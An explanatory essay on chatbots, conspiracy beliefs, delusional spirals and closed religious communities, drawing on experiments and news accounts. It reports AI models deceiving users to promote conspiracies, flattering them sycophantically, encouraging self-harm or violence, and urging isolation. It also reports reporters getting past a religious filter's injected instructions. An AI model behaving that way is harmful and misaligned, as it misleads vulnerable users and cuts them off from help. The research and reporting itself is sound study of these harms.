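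Whether asking questions or giving information works better may depend on what a person already knows. Ruth has seen a written record that contradicts her memory, so someone could help her just by asking what she makes of it. But if she wanted to know whether an earlier prophecy had failed before she was born, she could not find out by answering questions.

### Arguing for the conspiracy

A chatbot can also use the same method to spread a conspiracy theory. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against it. The researchers allowed the models to lie, except where the table mentions an instruction to be truthful.

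| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The models raised belief about as well as they lowered it. One participant's confidence that the government uses chemicals in aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation with standard GPT-4o. In the first two experiments, participants found the model that argued for their theory more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it. This may be because people enjoy hearing that their suspicions are right, which is also part of the problem with sycophantic chatbots.

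After each conversation in favour of a theory, another chatbot told the participant that the first had misled them, and corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell to about 6 points below its starting level. The participant who had been 99% sure about aircraft trails dropped to 10%. Arguments against a theory were also more likely to produce large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

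A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote conspiracies and usually argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Telling GPT-4o to be truthful weakened its case for a conspiracy by about two-thirds but did not remove its effect. A model can still mislead people by picking true facts that sound suspicious and leaving out the context.

These experiments also change how we should read the trials in which chatbots argued against conspiracy theories. The trials show that many people who distrust official accounts will accept a chatbot's testimony, but they don't show that evidence would persuade someone who distrusts the chatbot. Participants can rarely check a claim about the temperature of burning steel in the middle of a conversation, so they have to take the chatbot's word for it. False claims persuaded people about as well as true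 ones, which would be surprising if people were judging the evidence independently.

### What might carry over to closed communities

A participant who gives up a conspiracy theory after talking to a chatbot has done so without talking to another person. In that sense, the trials refute the strongest version of the claim that people need others to revise their beliefs. But the chatbot's facts came from engineers, journalists and other people who had investigated the matter, so it provided other people's help indirectly, as a library book does. It gave participants testimony and tested their reasoning without giving them a community to belong to.

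No published trial appears to have recruited members of closed communities or people who had recently left one. The report on the 2024 trial leaves open whether the dialogues would work on people active in conspiracy groups. Its participants were paid volunteers from online survey panels, and few dropped out once they learned what the conversation was about. The researchers doubted that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot.

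The participants also risked very little, because they gave their ratings privately and did not lose contact with relatives over a lower rating. Kerem Oktar, a cognitive scientist at Princeton, told Nautilus that some beliefs tie people to their families and communities, and that we should not expect information alone to have a large effect on those beliefs.

*Just the Facts* offers a partial test of this idea. Before the conversation, participants in the second experiment said how many of the people close to them agreed with their theory. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the dialogue still lowered belief by about 7 points more than a chat about something else did, compared with 13 points for all participants. The results were too imprecise to show whether agreement made a difference. Friends who agree with someone about the moon landings also won't necessarily shun them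 for changing their mind, as Ruth's aunt would shun her.

Privacy could be an advantage of using a chatbot. Ruth could ask it questions she would be afraid to ask her friends, because the elders would not find out unless they saw her phone.

A chatbot would have much less information about Ruth's congregation than about 9/11, though. People have investigated the best-known conspiracy theories for decades, but probably nobody has investigated what happened at her meeting. The chatbot could urge caution instead, as the model did after the attack on Trump. But Ruth suspects that a few powerful people have secretly falsified a record, which sounds rather like a conspiracy theory, so a chatbot instructed to talk people out of such theories might persuade her to trust the elders.

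Suppose it persuaded her to doubt them instead. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9, and 23% of those who had started above the midpoint ended below it, but most people still thought their theory more likely true than false. If Ruth's belief fell to 66%, she would probably keep attending. She would also have many other beliefs to reconsider, and the chatbot had little effect on beliefs it had not discussed. In the 2024 trial, belief in 15 common conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points out of 100. Black took two or three years to change her mind. The debunking trials tested only a single session, so we don't know from them how far somebody would get with a chatbot over two or three years.

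People may also respond well to a chatbot and then behave as before. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), researchers had chatbots talk to Reddit users who had posted toxic comments. Many of the users talked in good faith, and a sizeable minority reflected on what they had done or even said they were willing to change. But their later behaviour did not measurably differ from that of a control group. The study concerned rude comments rather than doctrines, and habits may be harder to change than opinions. Still, the users returned to their usual online surroundings after the conversation, as Ruth would return to her congregation.

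Recent leavers would be the easiest people to recruit for a better trial. Researchers could randomly offer them a chatbot, regular conversations with a person, or both, and ask a year later what they believed and whom they trusted. This would not show how a chatbot affects people who are still inside. A trial with current members would test that more directly, but a member could lose her family if her elders found the conversation.

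## When chatbots strengthen a false belief

In the debunking trials, researchers instructed a chatbot to argue against a false belief. Most people who discuss their ideas with a chatbot give it no such instruction, and it often agrees with them. This tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy. It comes partly from training, because developers adjust models towards answers that people rate highly, and people like to hear that they are right.

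Sometimes a chatbot keeps agreeing with a user for days or months. In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT a question about pi. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), the chatbot soon told him he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. When he objected that he hadn't graduated from high school, it replied that this gave him a unique perspective. He came to believe his mathematics could break encryption, and contacted American and Canadian authorities to warn them. This was a delusional spiral, a long chatbot conversation in which the user's confidence in a false belief keeps rising.

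### A rational user and an agreeable chatbot

It is tempting to think that only a gullible or ill person could spiral. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations to see whether it could also happen to a perfectly rational one. In their example, the user is unsure whether vaccines are safe, which they are. Each round goes as follows:

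1. The user says which view she leans towards. The more confident she is in a view, the more likely she is to voice it.
2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 3 in 5 chance of supporting the truth and a 2 in 5 chance of supporting the false view.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the view she has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.
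4. The user revises her confidence by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

She starts at 50% confidence in the false view, or odds of 1 to 1. She has a 3 in 5 chance of hearing each supporting item if the view is true and a 2 in 5 chance if it is not, so each one she hears multiplies her odds by 1.5. Eleven in a row bring her to 98.9% confidence, and twelve bring her odds to 1.5¹², about 130 to 1, or 99.2%. Each opposing item cancels one supporting item, so to pass 99% she has to hear twelve more items for the false view than against it.

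The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from none to all and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false view. Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but happened in half the conversations when every reply was sycophantic. Even one sycophantic reply in ten made them significantly more common. The table gives the chances for a conversation with no time limit, calculated from the model's rules. They would be somewhat lower within 100 rounds.

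| Share of replies that are sycophantic | Chance of a spiral |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 70% | 40% |
| All | 50% |

Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models give sycophantic replies 50% to 70% of the time. That doesn't mean a third of users will spiral, since real people have other sources and rarely spend 100 rounds on one question. The table does show that a chatbot can cause a spiral without trying to mislead the simulated user. It supports the truth when she leans towards it, but each reply affects what she says next, which in turn affects the chatbot's next reply. A chatbot that invented claims at random, ignoring her opinion, also caused some spirals, but fewer.

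### Why true facts and warnings did not prevent spirals

Stopping the chatbot from making things up made spirals less common but did not eliminate them. The researchers tested a chatbot that reported only real evidence but still chose whichever item suited the user. When the user voices the false view, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one of the two real items supports it. An impartial chatbot would give her such an item only 40% of the time. By the same arithmetic as in the table, a chatbot that always flattered its user but never lied would still cause a spiral about 15% of the time.

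The other remedy was to warn the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. She didn't know how often it was, so she had to estimate that while also deciding about vaccines. Spirals became much rarer, but at low and middling levels of sycophancy they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. The user noticed when the chatbot flattered her nearly all the time, and stopped learning from it. At lower levels, she correctly concluded that some of its replies were informative, but sometimes gave weight to the wrong ones. Combining the two remedies did not eliminate spirals either. A warned user was more vulnerable to selectively chosen facts than to invented ones, probably because selection is harder to detect.

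The title's claim about "ideal Bayesians" needs qualification. The user in the table reasons perfectly but falsely assumes that nobody has selected her evidence. The warned user doesn't assume this, and Bayes' rule limits how often she can go wrong. Averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, she can become 99% sure of the false view in at most one conversation in 99. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small increase in risk matters when a billion people use chatbots.

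Real users probably fall between the two. Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who believed he was living in a false universe, both came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering them, but they kept spiralling for a while.

### What the conversations contained

Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed the conversations of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, by their own account or their family's. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers defined 28 codes for user and chatbot behaviours, such as claiming that the chatbot was sentient, and used an AI model to apply them to every message. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's codes matched the majority judgement of human readers 78% of the time.

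More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, and more than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion. The first figure depends on a broad definition of sycophancy, which includes restating what the user had said. Chatbots did this in 36% of their messages, but a good listener might do it too. A clearer sign of sycophancy is that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. Often they restated an idea and then added that it was unique and important.

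All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person, and 15 expressed romantic interest in it. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. That may be because romance keeps people talking, or because people who are already absorbed become romantic.

The chatbots also often failed to respond safely when users expressed suicidal or violent thoughts. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages, and the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56% of the time and encouraged or enabled self-harm 10% of the time. When users expressed violent thoughts about others, the chatbots discouraged violence 17% of the time and encouraged or enabled it 33% of the time.

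These rates don't measure how common spirals are, because many of the participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no delusions. The logs cover some of the worst cases, mostly with one model, GPT-4o. They also don't show how the same people would have fared without a chatbot.

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) studied a larger but equally self-selected group. They coded 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a Canadian support organisation, about half of them by relatives, partners or friends of the chatbot users. Delusions were clearly present in 102 reports, and in 49% of those the chatbot had endorsed the beliefs. Of all 185 reports, 57% mentioned isolation and 33% the breakdown of a relationship. Isolation came up far more often in reports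 by other people than in reports by users, perhaps because other people notice it more or write only about the most severe cases.

An estimate from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, comes closer to measuring how many people might be affected. It puts the share of weekly users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07%, which would be about 560,000 of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. This includes some people who would have been ill anyway, and leaves out those whose false beliefs grow stronger without such signs.

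### Differences between models and products

A chatbot's behavior depends on the model and on how people reach it. Ordinary users type into a website or an app, while researchers usually send messages through a programming interface, which is easier to automate. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes. The study ran 14 openings about conspiracies, mania and home-made science with both GPT-4o and GPT-5 through each route, which made 56 conversations of 20 turns. Another AI model played the user, and research assistants graded every reply.

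GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, through the programming interface as on the website. It also referred the user to outside help 40 times more often on the website. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse on the website, but the difference was smaller. A test through the programming interface could therefore make a product look more or less dangerous than it is.

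On the website, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, while GPT-5 did so increasingly towards the end, when a user who is getting worse would need it more. GPT-5 still flattered the user almost once per turn, more often than it disagreed. Its behaviour was also unstable. In August 2025, a test through the programming interface found about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in GPT-5, and in October Kirgis and colleagues found roughly the reverse.

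The user in these conversations was simulated, which limits what we can learn from them. In one conversation, the simulated user said it had called a crisis line, was riding in an ambulance and had reached the hospital, all while typing, and GPT-5 responded as if this made sense. The human graders also agreed only moderately with each other.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real past conversations between chatbots and 18 people who had experienced spirals. The researchers asked newer models to write the chatbot's next reply at each of 589 points in these conversations. In the stretches chosen to test for delusional content, 86% of the original replies contained it, compared with 16% of replies from GPT-5.4, 64% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% from a version of Grok 4.20.

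The fall from 86% to 16% exaggerates the progress, because the researchers had picked stretches in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they gave the same stretches to GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate was 50%. The fairer comparison is between 50% and 16%, which is still a large improvement. However, newer and larger models were sometimes worse than older or smaller ones from the same company.

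A longer message history made several behaviours worse. When the user had expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm from 30% to 41%. Most safety tests use short conversations, so they may miss the situation in which spirals develop. The tests described here date from August 2026 and do not cover models released later that year, which may behave quite differently, given how much GPT-5 changed in two months.

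### Agreement in an ordinary quarrel

It takes an experiment to show how sycophancy affects people who were not already in trouble, because logs and audits cannot. Trying to give people delusions would be unethical, so Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used everyday quarrels in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

The researchers first tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models endorsed the user's behaviour in 51% of a set of Reddit posts where the forum's members had decided that the poster was in the wrong.

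Then 2,405 Americans took part in three experiments. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those whose actions it endorsed rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 75% of those whose actions had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose actions had been endorsed.

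The agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Participants still rated these replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Some called it objective or fair. Training a model on such ratings will tend to make it more sycophantic.

In one of the experiments, some participants were told that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who were told it came from a person trusted it more, but the reply influenced both groups' judgment equally. This matches the debunking trials, in which the label made no measurable difference. It also suggests that a friend who always takes your side could do the same damage. Cheng and colleagues think chatbots are more worrying than such friends because they agree more often and are always available.

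The experiments establish that ordinary adults become surer of themselves after hearing agreement than after hearing criticism, and that they prefer the agreement. The researchers left out a neutral chatbot because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. Without one, the experiments can't show how much of the difference came from agreement and how much from criticism. The critical chatbot may have made people doubt themselves while the agreeable one changed little. A single conversation about a quarrel is also very different from a spiral.

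### How a spiral resembles a closed group

Someone in a spiral hears the same belief confirmed many times a day, as a member of a closed group does, and has fewer and fewer people around who might question it. At first this is more like an epistemic bubble than an echo chamber, because other voices are missing but haven't been discredited. Sometimes the chatbot then discredits them. ChatGPT told Brooks that government agencies were watching him. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists reported cases in which a chatbot advised one user to sever all social ties and encouraged another to cut off people who were helping. The behaviors Moore and colleagues coded include chatbots explaining away evidence against the user's story and claiming to understand the user as nobody else did, and Ruth's elders do much the same.

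Ruth's congregation had a doctrine before she arrived, whereas a user and a chatbot make theirs up as they go along, and no other believers share it. Still, users who have never met tell similar stories. In 46% of the reports in which Morrin and colleagues found delusions, the user believed the AI was conscious.

People also lose less when they stop talking to a chatbot than when they leave an insular community, because nobody shuns them for it. They still face shame, wasted money, and the loss of a story in which they are important. Michigan Public reported that a man called James, who believed ChatGPT was a living being, spent $900 on a computer to free it from its makers. Unlike Ruth, who would lose her relatives by leaving, people in spirals are more likely to lose theirs by staying.

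The third difference is that a chatbot has no position of its own to defend. The elders want Ruth to believe one thing, while a sycophantic chatbot supports whatever she says. If she asked it about the meeting, it would reinforce whichever doubt she had that day, whether about the elders or about her own memory. In the simulation, a user who voices a doubt immediately gets support for it.

Real chatbots have not always behaved this way. Micky Small, a screenwriter in Los Angeles, came to believe through ChatGPT that she would meet a soulmate called Aven, whom she had known in past lives. In CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, she describes asking repeatedly whether Aven was real. The chatbot insisted that Aven existed and "brushes her teeth like anyone else". A model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, and Small's hundreds of pages of chat logs include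 a long story about her past lives and Aven. That may be why a single sceptical question did not change the story, and it would fit the finding that longer histories make models behave worse. A long conversation can therefore keep a belief in place when someone questions it, as a doctrine can, even though nobody planned it.

### How people came out

Small went to meet Aven twice. The first time, at a beach, nobody came, and she was distraught but carried on. About a month later she waited at a bookshop the chatbot had recommended, and when Aven again didn't come, the spiral ended. Like a believer whose date for the end of the world has passed, she had seen that the prediction was false, but she had no group to help her explain it away.

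Brooks began to doubt when the authorities did not reply to his warnings. He then took ChatGPT's claims to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which eventually told him that they could not be true. When he confronted ChatGPT, it admitted that none of it was real. So an AI system helped him give up the belief, though he had already begun to doubt it. It may also have mattered that Gemini had not spent weeks building the theory with him.

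Brooks then told his story to The New York Times, and James read it while he was still trying to rescue his chatbot. A few paragraphs in, he recognised his own experience. Chad Nicholls, who had spent six months building a therapy chatbot on ChatGPT's encouragement, learned about Brooks from a television report. His chatbot had already been failing its tests, and he had been asking ChatGPT whether the project was real. Neither man knew Brooks, and Brooks had no evidence about their projects. His testimony still gave them another explanation for what had happened to them, because he had been through the same thing.

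In other cases, people nearby mattered more, and they gave practical help that did not depend on winning an argument. Reboot's *Surviving AI Psychosis* is a first-person account by someone whose roommate and friend persuaded them to go to hospital, although the delusions continued there. The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025) describes a man who began to detach himself from his chatbot one night while stranded and sleeping rough in Oregon. A relative then helped him get home.

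Arguments from relatives seem to have worked poorly here too. In *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who had come out of spirals, and report that the interviewees had rejected the concerns of those around them, including their families. A founder of the Human Line support group, who goes by Dex, joined hoping to find a way to reconnect with his wife, who said she was communicating with spirits through ChatGPT. He has given up that hope, and they are divorcing.

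These accounts have the same weakness as the interviews with people who left closed groups. Journalists and researchers found most of the chatbot users through the support group, which presumably attracts people who think others' help matters. Brooks told the American public radio network NPR that if spirals were a disease, "the cure is human connection". Someone who got bored and closed the app would have no reason to join the group. Only eight of the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues read mentioned recovery, but the form asked about harm, so others may have recovered without saying so.

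The group mostly helps people after their spiral has ended, although it also tries to bring people out of one. Its members talk in text channels and weekly calls, and James values the disagreement and the slow replies, which he calls friction. Relatives of people still in spirals also belong to the group, and they can be upset when someone who has just come out of one speaks reverently about their chatbot. James thinks people like him benefit from these conversations because they see what a spiral does to a family.

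Some people keep using chatbots afterwards. One of the nine interviewees called them too useful to give up, and another had tried to get a chatbot's help in analysing the spiral. The analysis would probably work better in a new conversation than in the old one, where the whole story would still be in the model's context.

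## How closed communities could use AI to keep members' beliefs

A community that wanted to protect its doctrine could give members chatbots that support the doctrine and keep them away from anything that doesn't. This could deliberately produce something similar to the spirals that Allan Brooks and Micky Small fell into, which nobody planned. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues in a 2025 essay, "Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000", that such a community might last for a very long time.

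### Shlegeris's argument

Parents who dislike the surrounding culture can already teach their children at home, choose their books and live near families who agree with them. Shlegeris thinks this has never worked for long, because it is exhausting, the children grow up and meet other people, and the older generation dies. He argues that AI could change this in four steps:

1. AI makes the outside world more manipulative. At present only the very rich are worth a skilled manipulator's time, but AI labour could become cheap enough to target everyone. Culture would also change faster, so parents would have better reasons to shield their children.
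2. AI makes isolation easy. It could write thousands of novels that fit a community's values and are as gripping as anything outside, teach calculus without ever mentioning evolution, and read every message a child sends.
3. Isolation costs members less. People from closed communities often lack the qualifications and contacts they need for good jobs, which matters less if nobody has to work.
4. Many people would choose isolation. If they had to choose between a belief at the core of their identity and the principle of believing what they would believe if they were better informed, they would keep the belief. A devout Christian whose AI called the faith unfounded would change to another AI.

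In Shlegeris's main example, a pastor asks an AI how more contact with AI will affect the congregation. The AI answers that members will lose their religion unless they use AI to defend it, and recommends filters, monitoring, and lessons that prepare children to resist doubt. Some families follow this advice and keep their faith. If medicine also ends ageing, the elders who made the rules could still enforce them a thousand years later.

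The scenario assumes that humans keep control of AI systems, power remains spread among many people, everyone shares in the wealth AI creates, and no authority decides how far AI must expose people to other views. Shlegeris makes these assumptions to set aside more familiar dangers, and is not confident that events would go this way.

The fourth step is the hardest to assess, because the essay supports it only with a judgement about human psychology. The researchers who ran the first debunking trial similarly doubted that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a chatbot that argued with them. But most high-demand groups have high turnover, so many members are evidently less attached to their beliefs than Shlegeris's homeschoolers. The argument may hold even if most members aren't that attached, because parents and leaders would choose the filters for everyone else. Ruth, for example,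 would like to know whether the elders falsified the record of her meeting, but those elders would set up the congregation's chatbot.

### Losing the friend at work

Shlegeris is mainly concerned with what members read and hear. The accounts of people who left closed groups suggest a further danger, though his essay does not draw this inference. Adrianne Black met Matthew Stevenson at a college she had chosen partly for its low fees. One of Harris's interviewees made friends at work, another at a martial arts gym, and Vince happened to rent a flat from a Turkish Muslim. None of them seems to have been looking for someone to change their mind.

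A community would not need to forbid meetings with outsiders or censor anything if its members had little reason to go where they would meet them. A member with an AI tutor may never go to college, and one with a guaranteed income may never have colleagues. Suppose a member has a 5% chance each year of making a close friend outside the community. Over 20 years, the chance of making at least one is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If AI replaces most of the places where this could happen and the yearly chance falls to 1%, the 20-year chance falls to 18%.

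We don't know how much this would reduce the number of people who leave, because it is unclear how often such friends cause anyone to go. In most of the accounts, members became disillusioned because of something inside the group, and an AI tutor would not prevent that. But they might then have nobody outside to go to.

The guaranteed income might also help people leave. If the state paid Ruth directly, she could rent a room without her aunt's help. But if the payment went to the head of her household or the congregation managed it, she would be as dependent as before.

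### Meeting an honest chatbot

One reader replied to Shlegeris that nobody would sell a chatbot that stops its user from ever talking to an honest one. The reader argued that most members would therefore talk to an honest chatbot eventually, out of curiosity or by accident, and that it could gradually help them out of a bad situation. Shlegeris answered that parents who want to protect their children from dishonest chatbots could reasonably have their own AI watch all conversations with other chatbots, including honest ones.

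Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, or Haredim, already provide some evidence of how this works. *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026) describes a test that the news organisation Shomrim ran in a public computer room in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city. The computers had the strictest level of filtering, and the filter company says it inserts instructions into the AI. The reporters got round the restrictions in a few minutes. Posing as a religious student, they got ChatGPT to describe theologies that deny a supreme being and to encourage the student to join the army against his rabbis' wishes.

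Spiriton also interviewed Malki, a 21-year-old who had left a very insular Hasidic community about a year earlier. She had grown up believing that the outside world and the organisations that help people leave were monstrous, and she did not dare contact those organisations until a year after she left. When she began using AI, she was already thinking of leaving and had been writing down her thoughts. She first asked it about daily life, and later about jobs, the psychological effects of growing up in a large family, and how to tell her parents she was going. She says she cannot imagine having gone through it without AI.

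Malki's account is the closest evidence here to a test of what a chatbot could do for Ruth. Malki says that nobody could have proved to her that the outside world was not terrible, and that such fears "cannot be overcome alone", yet she believed what a chatbot told her about it. Perhaps she had heard fewer warnings about chatbots than about people. But she had started to doubt before she used one, and she is a single case in an article about AI's effect on Haredi life.

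Other evidence is less direct. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions and found that some users asked AI to evaluate and criticise religious doctrines, often treating its answers as a kind of logical authority. Other users objected that chatbots tend to reinforce what people already prefer. OpenAI counts about 70 million questions about religion on ChatGPT each week, 45% of them about Islam and 34% about Christianity, according to Evangelicals Now's *70 million religious questions put to ChatGPT each week* (2026). But according to Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible*, half of the questions about Christianity are attempts to understand the Bible, and devout people have as much reason to ask those as doubters do.

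Haredi leaders see chatbots as a threat. Sapir's *Jewish Technophobia* recounts that twenty-five rabbis banned them in June 2023, warning of heresy. The leaders of the Gur Hasidim went further in a February 2026 letter, which Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes at length. They forbade any "dialogue" with AI, even for work, but allowed supervised use of tools that only produce an output, such as an image. They complained that many people have found "a new, available and convenient friend", and there they seem to have identified what mattered most to Malki.

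A few months later, the leader of one branch of the Satmar Hasidim told followers that they must report anyone they knew had access to AI, according to Israel National News. Ruth's congregation deals with doubts the same way. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints is much milder. Its *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* says that members may use AI for research and editing, but that it cannot replace divine inspiration or relationships with other people.

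The strict bans may be hard to enforce, mostly because people need to earn a living. A Haredi man named David told Spiriton that several of his friends had removed their stricter filters because the filters made AI useless for their jobs. In *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, Keene describes a January 2026 meeting in Lakewood, New Jersey, where rabbis planned a day of fasting and ways to block AI services that work by text message. Haredi leaders told Keene that AI would eventually become unavoidable in online business, which their communities depend on. In Shlegeris's scenario, members no longer need to work, so they would lose this reason to remove the filter.

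### Chatbots built for a faith

Other religious bodies have built their own chatbots, and companies have built some for believers. Longbeard's Magisterium AI answers questions about Catholicism by drawing only from 27,000 church documents, and the company claims up to 100,000 monthly users (The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?*). The TryTank Research Institute developed the Episcopal Church's EpiscoBot (Axios' *Meet chatbot Jesus* (2025)). BIRN's *AI Jesus* reports that an Orthodox metropolis (roughly a diocese) in Athens released a chatbot, LOGOS, to give guidance based on Orthodox tradition.

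Some of these products invite doubters. Jesus Interactive, an app with a talking Jesus, asks users to bring "questions, doubts, gratitude, grief". According to *New Jesus avatar joins AI-powered religious app boom* (Rabey, 2026), its answers come from the King James Bible and biblical commentaries. A doubter who uses it will mostly hear how the tradition answers the doubt, which makes the app a sort of epistemic bubble.

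Creed, an app presented as a Christian companion, is more closely tied to particular churches. Its cofounder Adi Agrawal explained in Christianity Today's *Think of It As a Best Friend and Youth Pastor in Your Pocket* (2026) that the company further trains commercial models from OpenAI, Google and others on Scripture and denominational teaching. Each partner church can then set its own values on particular topics. Agrawal wants the app to give answers that a user's pastor, church leader or parents would agree with. On sensitive subjects such as gay marriage, it cites Scripture and tells the user to talk to a pastor or parents.

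Creed differs from Shlegeris's scenario in important ways. It had only about a dozen partner churches at the time of the interview, cuts users off after an hour, and directs them to church events. Its users can also open ChatGPT on the same phone. But Ruth's elders could use the same design, so that if she asked the chatbot about the written record, it would send her back to the people who wrote that record.

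Making a general model keep to a doctrine may not take a company. *FaithfulBench* (Kadous, Olsen and colleagues, 2026) tested how far five models' advice agreed with a user's religion. It used 555 personal dilemmas from seven religious traditions and, for comparison, secular philosophy. In each conversation, the model gave advice, the user pushed for the answer they wanted, and the model replied again. Two AI judges scored the advice from −1 (against the tradition) to +1 (what a wise companion within the tradition would endorse). The table gives the average scores after the user pushed back.

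| Model | Tradition not mentioned | One line naming the tradition | One-page guide to the tradition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.51 | +0.82 | +0.95 |
| Inkling | +0.48 | +0.79 | +0.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +0.35 | +0.69 | +0.88 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +0.09 | +0.54 | +0.91 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.42 | −0.12 | +0.37 |

In one dilemma, a Catholic had to make medical decisions for a dying father in a place that allowed assisted dying. GPT-5.6 Terra, which had been told only that the user was a practising Catholic, at first gave advice that matched church teaching. When the user then asked it to set the faith aside, it answered that in secular ethics the father's own choice would carry great weight, and its score fell from +1 to −1. Models given the one-page guide gave way to such requests much less often.

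Kadous and colleagues count it as a success when the model holds firm, and for a believer who wants help living by a faith, it probably is. But a doubter might also type "set the faith aside for a second", and a guide that stops the model from doing so would make it less useful to someone who wants an outside view. The experiment did not test this directly, because its users wanted help with a decision, not with doubts about the religion itself. It also did not include an insular group's guide. Such a guide might contain instructions to discredit former members or deny facts, and some models might refuse to follow it.

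The first column of the table also gives Haredi leaders some support. Kadous and colleagues read a sample of the low-scoring conversations and found that models without information about the user's faith tended to treat religious rulings as options and guilt as something to relieve. A general chatbot is therefore a less neutral outsider than it may seem. Binyamin Chuta, a rabbi whom Spiriton interviewed, makes nearly the same complaint, that AI lists every opinion on a question of religious law and people then do whatever is easiest.

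### How general models respond to a change of religion

A member considering leaving might ask a general chatbot what it thinks. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) sent 20 models messages from an imaginary user who had belonged to one religion for life and now felt drawn to another. The messages covered every possible switch among 14 affiliations, including atheism and agnosticism, for a total of 182 per model. Another model, GPT 5.4, rated each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). In a check on 28 replies, its ratings were usually within a point of the human consensus.

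Every model treated some religions differently from others. On average, the models favoured joining Catholicism, the Bahá'í faith and Sikhism over leaving them, and did the reverse for Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. The result for atheism and agnosticism is a little misleading, because the models tended to support both joining and leaving them. Nearly all the models discouraged joining Jehovah's Witnesses and encouraged leaving. The odds that a model would encourage leaving were 58% higher for Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholics, and the odds that it would encourage joining were 67% lower. Overall, Anthropic's models tended to discourage changes of religion, while the others tended to encourage them.

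Israelsen and colleagues do not claim that these differences are all bias. A model might reasonably be more cautious about a religion that demands a great deal or divides families. They tested only a single opening message and did not measure whether the replies affected anyone's decision. Models released since the study may respond differently.

Ruth's congregation resembles the Jehovah's Witnesses more than the Catholic Church, so a general model would probably lean slightly towards her leaving. If the elders had warned her that chatbots were hostile to the group, that leaning would confirm the warning, as outsiders' insults do in Nguyen's example of the ghosts from Mars. A model that treated all religions alike would be harder to discredit this way.

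General models may also influence whom a doubter talks to next. In Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), David Wingate, a computer scientist who worked on related studies, said that models encourage users to discuss their problems with parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not with clergy. Many believers would reasonably see this as a failing. But for Ruth, whose clergy are the problem, a therapist might become the outside relationship she lacks.

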